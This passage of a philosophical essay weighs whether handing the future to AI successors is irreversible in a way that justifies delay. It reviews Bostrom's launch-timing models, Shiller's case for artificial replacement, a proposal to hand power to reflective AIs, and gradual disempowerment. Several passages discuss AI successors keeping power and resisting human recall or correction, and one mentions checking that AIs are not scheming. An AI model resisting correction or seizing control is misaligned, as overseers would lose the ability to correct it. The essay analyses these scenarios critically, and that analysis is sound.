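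If people could also choose how quickly to build the system, those starting with a 50% risk should skip the first five years and pause for the same 1.3 years, launching five years earlier. Bostrom's phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" describes this approach of building the system quickly and then pausing before launch.

The advice to hurry depends on a burst of progress that nobody has yet seen, and on people being able to stop when the time comes. Bostrom thinks the leading company might use up its lead over its rivals on extra precautions, but he estimates that any current lead is a few months.

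He also models a pause in which researchers test the system repeatedly. The chance that it fails a test equals its actual risk, so the tests usually reveal a system that is almost certain to kill everyone but rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In this model, people should launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthened the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowered the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortened the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raised the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People were better off with testing in both cases, so the chance to learn can be a reason to launch sooner.

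Waiting would carry much less risk of death if medicine improved without help from superintelligence. Suppose people became confident that treatments would slow ageing by 90% within five years. Bostrom calculates that 50 years of extra safety research would then expose them to no more risk of death than a wait of less than ten years does now. He gives no probability for such a breakthrough, which is a large gap in a paper about how long to wait. People who want a long delay have good reason to spend money on ageing research first.

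A badly run pause could do more harm than good. It might push AI development into secret or military programmes, or governments might build a surveillance system to enforce it. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, progress might be dangerously sudden when it ended. Bostrom lists these and about ten other dangers, and says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

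### What the paper leaves out

Bostrom's paper is about when to launch superintelligence and takes no position on whether AI systems should replace people. The people now alive either live for centuries, in the good outcome, or all die, in the bad one. Any AI systems that survive them are given no value in the calculation, because Bostrom set aside the moral status of digital minds along with several other "arcane" subjects. Someone could accept all his numbers without having any view on whether a world of AI successors would be good. The paper gives existing people no reason to hurry towards that world if they would not live to enjoy it.

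Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, accepts that Bostrom has not joined the people who want AI to replace humanity, but he is still appalled by Bostrom's paper. He objects that Bostrom published the analysis that favours haste and left the interests of future generations for later work. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom reach a reckless conclusion and then say, if challenged, that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

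Haggstrom also doubts that the paper describes what existing people want, since many of them, like him, care about future generations. He thinks the average person would not accept a 20% risk, or even a 1% risk, of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a risk.

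Bostrom answered similar complaints from readers in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated and more plausible view, and that philosophers may have to examine the parts separately. He responded to the point that people care about their children by saying that they also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. When a reader complained that the surgery comparison ignored the patient's preferences, he said the patient presumably makes the final decision and analysis can inform it.

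The defence of his method seems fair, since "Astronomical Waste" isolated the opposite view in the same way. His answer about the patient is weaker, because a surgeon needs the consent of only one person, whereas a launch would affect eight billion people, including those who had refused.

Another reader pointed out that if earlier generations had reasoned like this, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom's simplest calculation allows such gambles. Suppose alchemists had found an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing them all. Using it would have raised average life expectancy from 40 years to 70, but we would probably not exist today.

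The sum also comes out the same for a 97% chance that everyone dies and for the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would find the second outcome appalling, but the survivors could have children and rebuild. Anyone who gives future people even a little weight should think the gamble is even worse. When a reader raised this, Bostrom replied that there may be separate reasons not to kill a random part of the population, including the inequality it would create. That is true, but it doesn't answer the point about the survivors, which Parfit made when he compared the two nuclear wars.

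### A calculation for succession

None of these models includes the value of the successors themselves. Suppose that a future directed by AI successors would be worth 100 if they turned out well and nothing if they turned out badly, and that the chance of their turning out well is 0.7. A future that humans continued to direct would be worth 60. (These numbers are invented and include everything that matters on whatever moral view the reader holds.)

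| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Succession now | 0.7 × 100 | 70 |
| Permanent refusal | 60 | 60 |
| Wait, learn for certain, then choose | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 | 88 |

Waiting is worthwhile if the loss from delay is less than 18, the quasi-option value from the economists' model. All of that value comes from the three cases in ten in which people discover that the successors would be bad and keep the human-led future instead. As with the forest, there would be no reason to wait if people could reverse the step immediately and without loss.

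Waiting probably won't show for certain whether a successor is good. A test that approved all the good successors but caught only half of the bad ones would raise the value of waiting to 79, a gain of 9. If the test also rejected a third of the good successors, that gain would disappear, because each good successor rejected loses 40.

A rival might also act first, with probability *r*. If the rival's successors would be as good or bad as anyone else's, the gain from waiting with perfect learning is 18(1 − *r*) minus the loss from delay. At *r* = 0.5, before subtracting that loss, perfect learning is worth 9, and the test that catches half the bad successors is worth 4.5.

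A careless rival makes the problem worse. If its successors had only an even chance of turning out well, waiting would be worth 88 − 38*r*, which is less than 70 once *r* is above about 0.47. People who would all prefer to wait might then rush because they fear one another. An agreement that reduced *r* would help them a lot, even if nobody learned anything faster.

Delay itself does little harm if the future is long and everyone in it counts. The main drawback is then that humanity might die out while it waits. If the background risk of this is 0.1% a year and ends when people decide, waiting *t* years is worth 88 × 0.999ᵗ, which stays above 70 for about 229 years. Someone who counts only the people now alive should be far less patient, since nearly all of them would be dead within a century.

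### Whether reflection would produce knowledge

To get the full 18, people would have to find out whether the successors would have experiences, whether those experiences would be good, and whether their aims were worth pursuing. Research might answer some of these questions. But if no possible evidence could settle whether a machine feels anything, a thousand years of reflection would bring people no closer to answering that one, and they would still bear the losses from the delay.

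The burst of progress Bostrom describes suggests that people will learn most once the system exists. Charlier likewise warns that some information comes only from acting. With AI, though, people can act by building a system, studying it and giving it limited work, without handing over the future to it. They could learn a good deal this way before taking the step they cannot undo, as long as the system stayed under their control.

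Safety tests would answer only part of the question. A system could pass every test, never harm anyone, and still have no experiences. A world containing only such systems might be worth nothing. Someone who wants a delay in order to judge the successors has to fund research on their minds as well as their safety.

### Whether later deciders would use the choice well

The calculation assumes that people who learn the truth will act on it. Sunstein uses the term "precommitment value" for what people gain by giving up flexibility that they, or others, might misuse. A constitution binds later governments to firm rules, and a country that commits itself to retaliating may deter an attack. Regulators might similarly pay to bind themselves against interest groups, short-sightedness or weakness of will. Sunstein suggests that the precautionary principle may make more sense as a commitment to protect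 the environment than as a way to stay flexible.

Suppose later deciders approved AI succession whatever the evidence, perhaps because companies had spent years lobbying for it. In the example above, waiting would then gain nothing, because it would be worth 70 minus the loss from the delay. It would still be better than a permanent ban, which is worth 60, as long as that loss was less than 10.

The ban looks better if good successors are less likely. If the chance of good successors is 0.4, succession now is worth 40, refusal is still worth 60, and waiting with perfect learning is worth 76. Let *k* be the chance that later deciders follow the evidence, and suppose they otherwise approve succession whatever it shows. Leaving the choice to them is worth 76*k* + 40(1 − *k*), which exceeds 60 only if *k* is above about 0.56. Someone who trusts later deciders less than that should prefer to ban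 succession now, if a ban would last.

Later deciders might also postpone good successors each time the launch date arrives, which would amount to a permanent ban that nobody chose. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge might always be healthy and some way from old age, so each new group would have its own reasons to wait.

A less drastic commitment could guard against both mistakes. People could decide in advance what evidence they would require, who would judge it and when they would have to revisit the question. But Sunstein warns that a commitment can cause problems that would justify another commitment. A standard of evidence set in 2030 might look foolish by 2060, and people would then want to be able to change it.

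### Who pays for the delay

Old and ill people have the least time to wait, so Bostrom thinks that, other things being equal, they should want superintelligence sooner than young and healthy people do. He thinks the same of people whose lives are poor or miserable, because they have less to lose and more to gain. If benefits to the worst off deserve extra weight, the best delay for the whole population is shorter.

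Bostrom considers the view that about seventy years is a full life and that people gain little by living longer. On that view, the young would have the stronger claim, since an early catastrophe could deprive them of years that the old have already had. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unappealing mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is fairly good evidence that old people value their lives, but the patients were not choosing whether to risk other people's lives.

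Sunstein insists that people analyse who loses from keeping an option open separately from whether keeping it open is worthwhile. Waiting might be worth 18 to humanity as a whole and still be very bad for an 85-year-old woman. Nobody could compensate her afterwards, but a government that supported a delay could at least spend more on medicine and care in the meantime.

How much she loses depends on what the AI could do for her in time. Bostrom expects systems just short of AGI to cut death rates slowly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take years to spread. If that were also true of superintelligence, a delay of a year or two might make little difference to her. AI systems might also provide the medicine she needs without taking over the future. The 170,000 deaths a day are a reason to want better medicine soon, but they count against delaying succession only if people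 cannot have that medicine without succession.

### The delays people proposed in 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. The group does not expect people to prevent superintelligence, Axios' *First look* reported. It wants the United States and China to agree to a slowdown that each can verify, with several companies in several countries developing AI slowly and disclosing nearly everything about their work. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, said the change should take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

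Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has asked for much less, an extra year or two. At the other extreme, in 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a treaty with no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

Suppose superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, so the 2040 plan would delay it by ten years. At the current rate, about 620 million people, nearly 8% of the population, would die in that time. If a successful launch would have saved almost all of them, and only people now alive count, the delay is worth it when it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than about eight percentage points. The threshold would be about 0.8 points for a one-year delay and 1.6 points for a two-year delay.

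Someone who thinks the starting risk is 20%, and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, should favour both the ten-year and the two-year delay. Ten years would cut the risk by about 13 points, and two years by nearly 4. Someone who starts from 5% should reject both, since ten years would cut the risk by only about 3 points and two years by about 1. But if humanity's survival is what counts, and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, both delays are worth it even from a starting risk of 5%.

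Amodei's year or two is close to the pause Bostrom favours, provided it comes once the system exists. The 2040 plan would also slow the work leading up to that system, which conflicts with Bostrom's advice to get there quickly. But countries that reached that point with no way to check on each other might not dare to pause at all, and the plan would give them years to set up the checks.

The AI Futures Project wants time to solve safety problems and prepare governments, and Bostrom's short pause is for testing. Neither proposal is a long reflection on AI succession, so people could use the extra time well and still not know whether the lives of AI successors would be worth having.

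## Whether AI succession is irreversible in a way that matters

AI succession would close off some futures for good, and so would putting it off. Whether this calls for special caution depends on which futures each course closes off and who could reopen them. Four questions help to separate the cases:

1. Does the step close off futures that the alternatives leave open?
2. For how long would those futures stay closed?
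3. Do they matter, by whatever standard of value one accepts?
4. Would anyone still be able and willing to correct a mistake?

A step earns a premium if it closes off valuable futures for a long time and leaves nobody likely to reopen them. Jones's afternoon of tennis fails this test straight away, since it closes off almost nothing. (The questions have to be asked at a sensible level of detail, since a fine enough description makes every act equally permanent.)

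### Three kinds of succession

The answers differ a good deal between the forms that succession might take. Here the alternative to each is to wait.

| Question | Humans extinct, AIs continue | Humans alive but without control | Authority that AIs could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it close off? | Every future with people in it | Futures that people direct | Nothing lasting, if the AIs return it |
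| For how long? | For good, unless AIs make humans again | As long as the AIs keep control | Until the AIs return it |
| Does that matter? | Yes, if human survival has value of its own; otherwise only if the AIs' future is worse | Yes, if self-government has value of its own; otherwise only if AIs govern worse | Only if the AIs keep the authority or misuse it |
| Who could correct a mistake? | Only the AIs | The AIs, and people if they still had the means | The AIs, and people if the AIs obeyed them |

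Even human extinction, which seems the simplest case of an irreversible loss, might be partly undone. AIs would remain, and with advanced biology they might one day recreate human beings from stored genetic records. Someone who cares about the biological species might count that as a recovery. Someone who cares about an unbroken line of families and traditions would see it as closer to a copy of what was lost. It would not bring back anyone who had died, and it would happen only if the AIs chose to do it, which AIs that had wiped people out on purpose presumably would not.

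People who survived without control could ask for it back, but they might no longer be able to use it. If machines had run the power grid for a century, a country could vote to run the grid itself and find that nobody knew how. How long the loss lasts depends partly on which skills, property and legal powers people keep.

The easiest form of AI succession to undo would be something like an AI system running a city's courts for ten years under a charter that lets the citizens end the arrangement. Even then, the decision could be revocable without its outcomes being reversible, a distinction Verbruggen draws. If AI rulers had spent their ten years creating a billion new minds with rights of their own, a later human government could take back the authority, but those minds would still exist and have rights.

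### The case for treating humans as replaceable

Opponents of special treatment mostly dispute the importance of the futures that succession would close off. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, starts from Bostrom's argument that extinction would prevent an astronomical number of future lives. Barnett accepts this for an asteroid that ends intelligent life on Earth. But AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, build their own civilisation and perhaps spread through space. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a terrible disaster for the eight billion people now alive, and he thinks it should be weighed against the lives that faster AI progress could save, without counting an astronomical number of future lives as lost.

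Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), goes much further and argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction. The argument has three steps:

- If people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively small cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
- Artificial creatures could have much better lives than humans do, and could use land, energy and materials more efficiently.
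- So once people can make such creatures, they should let humanity end and devote its resources to them.

Shiller supports the opening principle by comparing it with one most people already accept, that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by leaving behind a much hotter planet, even though the people who suffered would owe their existence to that choice. He sees no good way to accept a duty not to make the future much worse while denying a matching reason to make it much better.

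He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, and says only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing".

Shiller thinks people who find this repellent are showing the kind of attachment that leads people to favour their own sex or race. Some opponents of delaying AI also call this attachment speciesist. They argue that if what matters about a being is whether it can enjoy its life, suffer or want things, then preferring the human species is no more justified than preferring one's own nation.

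The charge of favouring our own species fits some reasons for delay better than others. It fits someone who would refuse any successor that was not human, however happy and wise. It also fits Cohen's bias towards what already exists, at least when the thing to keep is humanity, although Cohen would call this cherishing something valuable, not prejudice. It doesn't fit someone who wants to know first whether the successors would feel anything, because that person would want the same evidence before biological people who might be unconscious took over.

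Barnett replies that such doubts are confused because they assume, without justification, that living tissue has a special quality that computers can't reproduce. He may be right, but even if the doubters are probably wrong, the premium depends on how much doubt remains. In the earlier succession example, good successors were worth 100, bad ones nothing and a human-led future 60. If the chance of good successors rises from 70% to 90%, finding out for certain is still worth 6, down from 18.

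Shiller avoids the problem by assuming that people will be able to make artificial minds like natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish. Anyone sure of this would have little left to learn. But he admits that it is "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that we could ever know whether we had made such minds. His thesis applies only once people can build creatures with better lives, so it gives them no reason to step aside before they know that they can.

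He would allow small human communities to survive for the sake of diversity, since he thinks a token number of people would provide nearly all the value of keeping the species. This concession matters more for irreversibility than he suggests, because a community with protected land and the freedom to grow would also make it possible to return to a human-led future. On the same figures as before, with a 70% chance of good successors, setting aside 1% of the AI future would reduce the expected value by less than 1, while a certain return if the successors turned out badly would add 18. The return is far from certain, because bad successors might not let the community grow. Still, even a small chance of it could justify setting aside the land.

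### Whether AIs would be like the next generation

Every generation dies and leaves the world to people with different values. Hardly anyone considers this a catastrophe, so some opponents of delay ask why replacement by AIs should be much worse. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that young people eventually take over most decisions without anyone choosing to hand them power. Human values will drift over long periods anyway, and people could stop that only by locking in present values, as if the ancient Egyptians had forced every later society to share theirs.

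In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher makes the comparison with children more warmly. He argues that creating beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities could give people's lives more meaning. One of his reasons concerns the "collective afterlife", meaning the human-like lives that continue after we die.

Ordinary generational change is completely irreversible when judged by the questions about closed futures and time. Nobody who lived in 1800 will ever direct anything again. Comparing AI succession to generational change is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks permanence alone makes a change suspect.

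But parents have no option to wait. They will die whether or not they approve of the young, and without children there would be no human future, so refusing the next generation preserves no options. They also have much less to find out, since nobody seriously doubts that a newborn will feel pain. Both facts make any irreversibility premium small. Humanity, by contrast, could put off AI succession for centuries, and it knows far less about what its AI successors would be like.

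Generations also overlap. Young people spend decades among adults who teach them, argue with them and hold most of the power. If one group of twenty-year-olds turned out dangerous, everyone else could still restrain them.

AI succession might resemble a change of human generation in some ways. Developers train AI systems on human writing, and a society could bring them into positions of trust a few at a time over a century, which would be much closer to a change of generation than a sudden transfer would. It would still lack the variety that comes from children having different upbringings, because a company can copy one system a million times, and a flaw in the original would then appear in every copy.

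It is also unclear how far the successors' values would drift. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* sees a moderate argument that other humans who reflect on their preferences might end up with views like one's own. Opponents answer that human data and training methods will shape real AIs, so they will not be random minds. Both points are reasonable, but neither establishes how far an AI's values would move after training stopped. The generational comparison assumes that the drift would be about as large as it is between humans, and people would want to wait partly to find out whether that is true.

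### Equal ignorance about both futures

Another argument against delay is that an AI civilisation might turn out much better than a human one or much worse, and nobody knows which, so people have no more reason to treat delay as the default than acceleration. On this view, delay might also entrench human values that are worse than the AIs' would have been.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human-led future would be worth 60 and an AI-led one either 100 or 20, with even odds. Both are worth 60 on average, so someone who had to choose permanently today would have no reason to prefer either. Someone who could learn the AI-led future's value first would choose it only if it was worth 100, and would otherwise keep the human-led future, for an average of 80. Waiting is therefore worth up to 20 even though neither option looks better today, as with the river diversion that had no expected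 harm.

The gain from waiting is largest when the odds are even. In this example, finding out is worth 19.6 whether the estimate is 51% or 49%. That also answers the complaint that nobody should commit the world to a pause because of a 51% estimate that a slightly different analysis would change to 49%.

So symmetric uncertainty does not support indifference, unless the losses from waiting are too great or people learn too little from it. If people had only a one-in-ten chance of learning the truth, waiting would be worth 2, and the losses from delay could easily be larger. Opponents of delay would have a stronger argument if they stressed this possibility instead of appealing to ignorance alone.

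Barnett argues that anyone who defends delay by its effects on the far future must show that it would have some permanent and predictable effect, beyond postponing an inevitable transition to an AI-controlled world. Most people would not believe such a claim about housing policy.

Postponing the same succession by fifty years would probably make little difference a billion years later. A delay that let people choose good successors over bad ones might make a large difference, if the successors kept their character. If later events would erase even that difference, then succession is not irreversible in a way that matters and calls for no extra caution on that ground. Nobody has to predict today which way the effect will go, because the value of waiting comes from what people would learn. Barnett still has a point, because fifty years of observation might be enough to learn whether AI systems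 feel anything, but people would learn much less about what an AI civilisation would be like after a million years.

He also doubts that people should generally be more cautious before enormous changes. He can't identify a historical case where that reasoning clearly proved right, and he sees no reason to think Britain should have industrialised much more slowly. He says planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and improved the next version.

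In all of those cases, people were still there to make improvements. After a crash, investigators look for the cause and an airline can ground its fleet. Industrial Britain could pass laws about children's hours in factories. Barnett's history is good evidence for trying out AI systems in limited jobs, but it provides little evidence about giving away the power to take them out of service.

### Successors that can change their minds

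Bostrom and MacAskill worried that after lock-in nobody would be able, or want, to correct a mistake. In an essay written for Forethought in June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog proposes giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect carefully on ethics and revise their values when they meet better arguments. Bentham's Bulldog thinks such AIs would correct mistakes themselves, and that they could be wiser, kinder and faster than people, and less likely to ignore the interests of enormous numbers of digital minds.

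Under the proposal, people should first have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, and that they are good at philosophy, coherent, highly intelligent and unwilling to lock in whatever they currently value. The AIs should also have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company. Meeting these demanding conditions would take time, so the essay's view of when to hand over is closer to the cautious one than its title suggests.

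The essay suggests that if handing power to AIs is irreversible, leaving it with humans might be too, because humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. Bentham's Bulldog does not find it obvious that leaving power with humans, when it might later pass to AIs, is less risky than giving it to AIs, when it might later pass back to humans.

We can test this with the succession example, which has values of 100, 0 and 60 and a 70% chance of good successors. Suppose that whoever starts in charge learns whether the successors are good so soon that the delay hardly matters. Let *h* be the chance that humans would hand over power to successors they had found to be good, and *a* the chance that bad successors would hand power back.

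Value of starting with humans = 60 + 28*h*

Value of starting with AIs = 70 + 18*a*

If both transfers were certain, either course would be worth 88, so it wouldn't matter who started. If bad successors would never give up power, starting with humans is better when *h* is above about 0.36. If there is an even chance that they would give it up, *h* has to be above about 0.68. So the essay is right that human control has no automatic advantage. Its low opinion of human motives is also relevant, because *h* would be low if people ignored what they learned about good successors.

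But *a* is the chance that bad successors would step down, so the willingness of good ones doesn't affect it. An AI government that turned out to have no experiences might still obey the law and leave office, but one that had acquired bad aims would probably want to keep the power to pursue them. The successors that most need correcting are therefore likely to resist it, which is a reason to expect *a* to be low.

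Reflective AIs would also use their own standards to decide what to correct. If they concluded, after long thought, that they should turn the Earth's farmland over to computers full of happy minds, they would consider this an improvement, though people might consider it a mistake that ought to be corrected. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if there are objective moral truths, people ought to follow them too, and if there aren't, the AIs should pursue a fair compromise between the values that humans would reach on reflection. Bentham's Bulldog would find out which is true by asking the AIs, once people have checked their philosophical ability by surveying philosophers and setting tests. Such checks could measure skill in argument, but they would be a weak guide to whether the AIs' conclusions were right, because philosophers disagree about those.

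The essay suggests that an early handover would ideally come with a legal process for humans to take back control, similar to a constitutional convention. That would move succession towards the reversible column of the table, and it is the essay's most useful suggestion for anyone who worries about permanence.

A legal power of recall fits poorly with the rest of the proposal, however. The essay compares a human veto over wise AIs to a novice's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, and the same comparison would count against letting humans recall the AIs. It also suggests handing over power by giving digital minds political rights, so that they eventually make nearly all decisions because they greatly outnumber humans. A recall by majority vote would then need the AIs' consent, while one reserved for humans would take power from the great majority of citizens, which Bentham's Bulldog would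 presumably think unjust. A legal recall might therefore work well in the early years but have little effect later.

A compromise in the essay could do more. Humans would keep the solar system, or at least a large share of its resources, and reflective AIs would decide what happens in the rest of space. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so neither side would give up much. But the arrangement would have to last for a very long time after AIs became able to break it, and the people living under it could not enforce it.

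### When nobody decides

All this assumes that somebody decides to hand over power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any such decision and without AIs plotting to take it. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well at present partly because they need people. Pay for work makes up around 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending around 70%. Even cruel regimes have relied on people to work and serve, and have eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

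If AIs did nearly all the work, that dependence would end. A firm that kept humans checking every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Young people would have less reason to train for jobs that AIs were about to take, which would make the AIs harder to do without. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters. It might try to protect human jobs, but the companies could use their growing wealth to change its policy and public opinion.

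In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might stay rich while losing their influence over what the economy is for, and rapid growth could hide the change. In the more severe one, AIs might outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible" and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

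The argument is about incentives, and there is little direct evidence for it yet, since the labour share has stayed remarkably stable for over a century. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios of this kind assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. An interruption could be a chance to change course. If mass unemployment threw a country into turmoil and stalled its AI industry, people might recover some control before they had forgotten how to use it.

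An irreversibility premium is hard to apply to gradual disempowerment because there is no obvious step to apply it to. The forest's owner made one choice on one day, whereas gradual disempowerment happens through many small choices. A company replaces an accountant and could hire another accountant next year. The same is true of every other company that does this, so each step seems reversible on its own. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that a gradual loss of control does not come from a single agent causing a single defining event, and concludes that much of the work of managing it would have to happen downstream, as AI spreads through society.

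One solution is to divide the premium between the steps. Suppose a government replaces its officials with AI in twenty equal cuts. Below some number of officials, those remaining would no longer know enough to rebuild a human administration, but nobody knows that number, and every possible value is equally likely. Each cut then has a one-in-twenty chance of removing the ability to rebuild. If keeping that ability is worth 18, each cut should carry a premium of 0.9. An official who asked only whether the latest cut was reversible would set the premium at zero every time.

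This works in theory, but a company that replaces its accountants gets the whole saving and bears almost none of the loss, so it won't charge itself the premium. Someone would have to impose it through a tax or a rule. Or governments could spend the money directly on keeping the change reversible, for example by paying some surgeons, engineers and judges to go on practising after machines had become better at their jobs. The premium would then be more like a yearly expense than a delay.

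Bentham's Bulldog expects decisive moments even in a slow transition. AIs might come to do much of the work and take part in culture, but a full handover would eventually require people to give them control of the legal system. If so, a premium could apply to that step. But Breyer's observation about the causeway applies fairly strongly here. By the time a parliament voted on whether AIs should run the courts, so many people might depend on them that the vote would only confirm a change that had already happened. Applying a premium several decisions earlier would do more good, but it would also be harder to persuade anyone to accept it then.

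### Whether anything of value has gone

Suppose people did everything as carefully as possible. They waited, learned that AI successors would have rich and happy lives, and then let humanity die out peacefully, without killing or deceiving anyone. Those who value human continuity and those who value welfare wherever it occurs would agree on all these facts, including that humanity's future had ended permanently.

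Someone who counts only welfare and someone who values humanity for its own sake would still disagree about whether the irreversibility mattered. The first would say that one set of good lives had followed another, with more happiness than before, and would see no more reason for regret than when one family moves out of a house and a happier one moves in. The second would say that something irreplaceable had ended, and that the successors' happiness could outweigh the loss but not cancel it.

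Opponents of the second view sometimes try to show that hardly anyone holds it. They might ask people to choose between a hundred blissful years for everyone alive, after which humanity dies painlessly and sentient aliens inherit the Earth, and two years of misery for everyone, after which a new set of humans carries on the species. Most people would probably choose the hundred years. But this shows only that there are some sacrifices they wouldn't make for continuity. A fairer test would offer the same happy century either way and ask whether they cared if humans or aliens came next.

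Both groups would call succession by AIs without experiences a permanent and terrible loss. But they would disagree about humans refusing succession forever. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future nobody steered by any moral values would have less than 1% of the value of the best one, and expects a similar future if people keep control. Someone who believes that would see keeping humans in charge indefinitely as the irreversible catastrophe, while someone who values human continuity might see it as the thing most worth protecting.

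More research on AI minds could settle whether the successors were happy, but not whether their happiness was a replacement for humanity or only a consolation for its loss.
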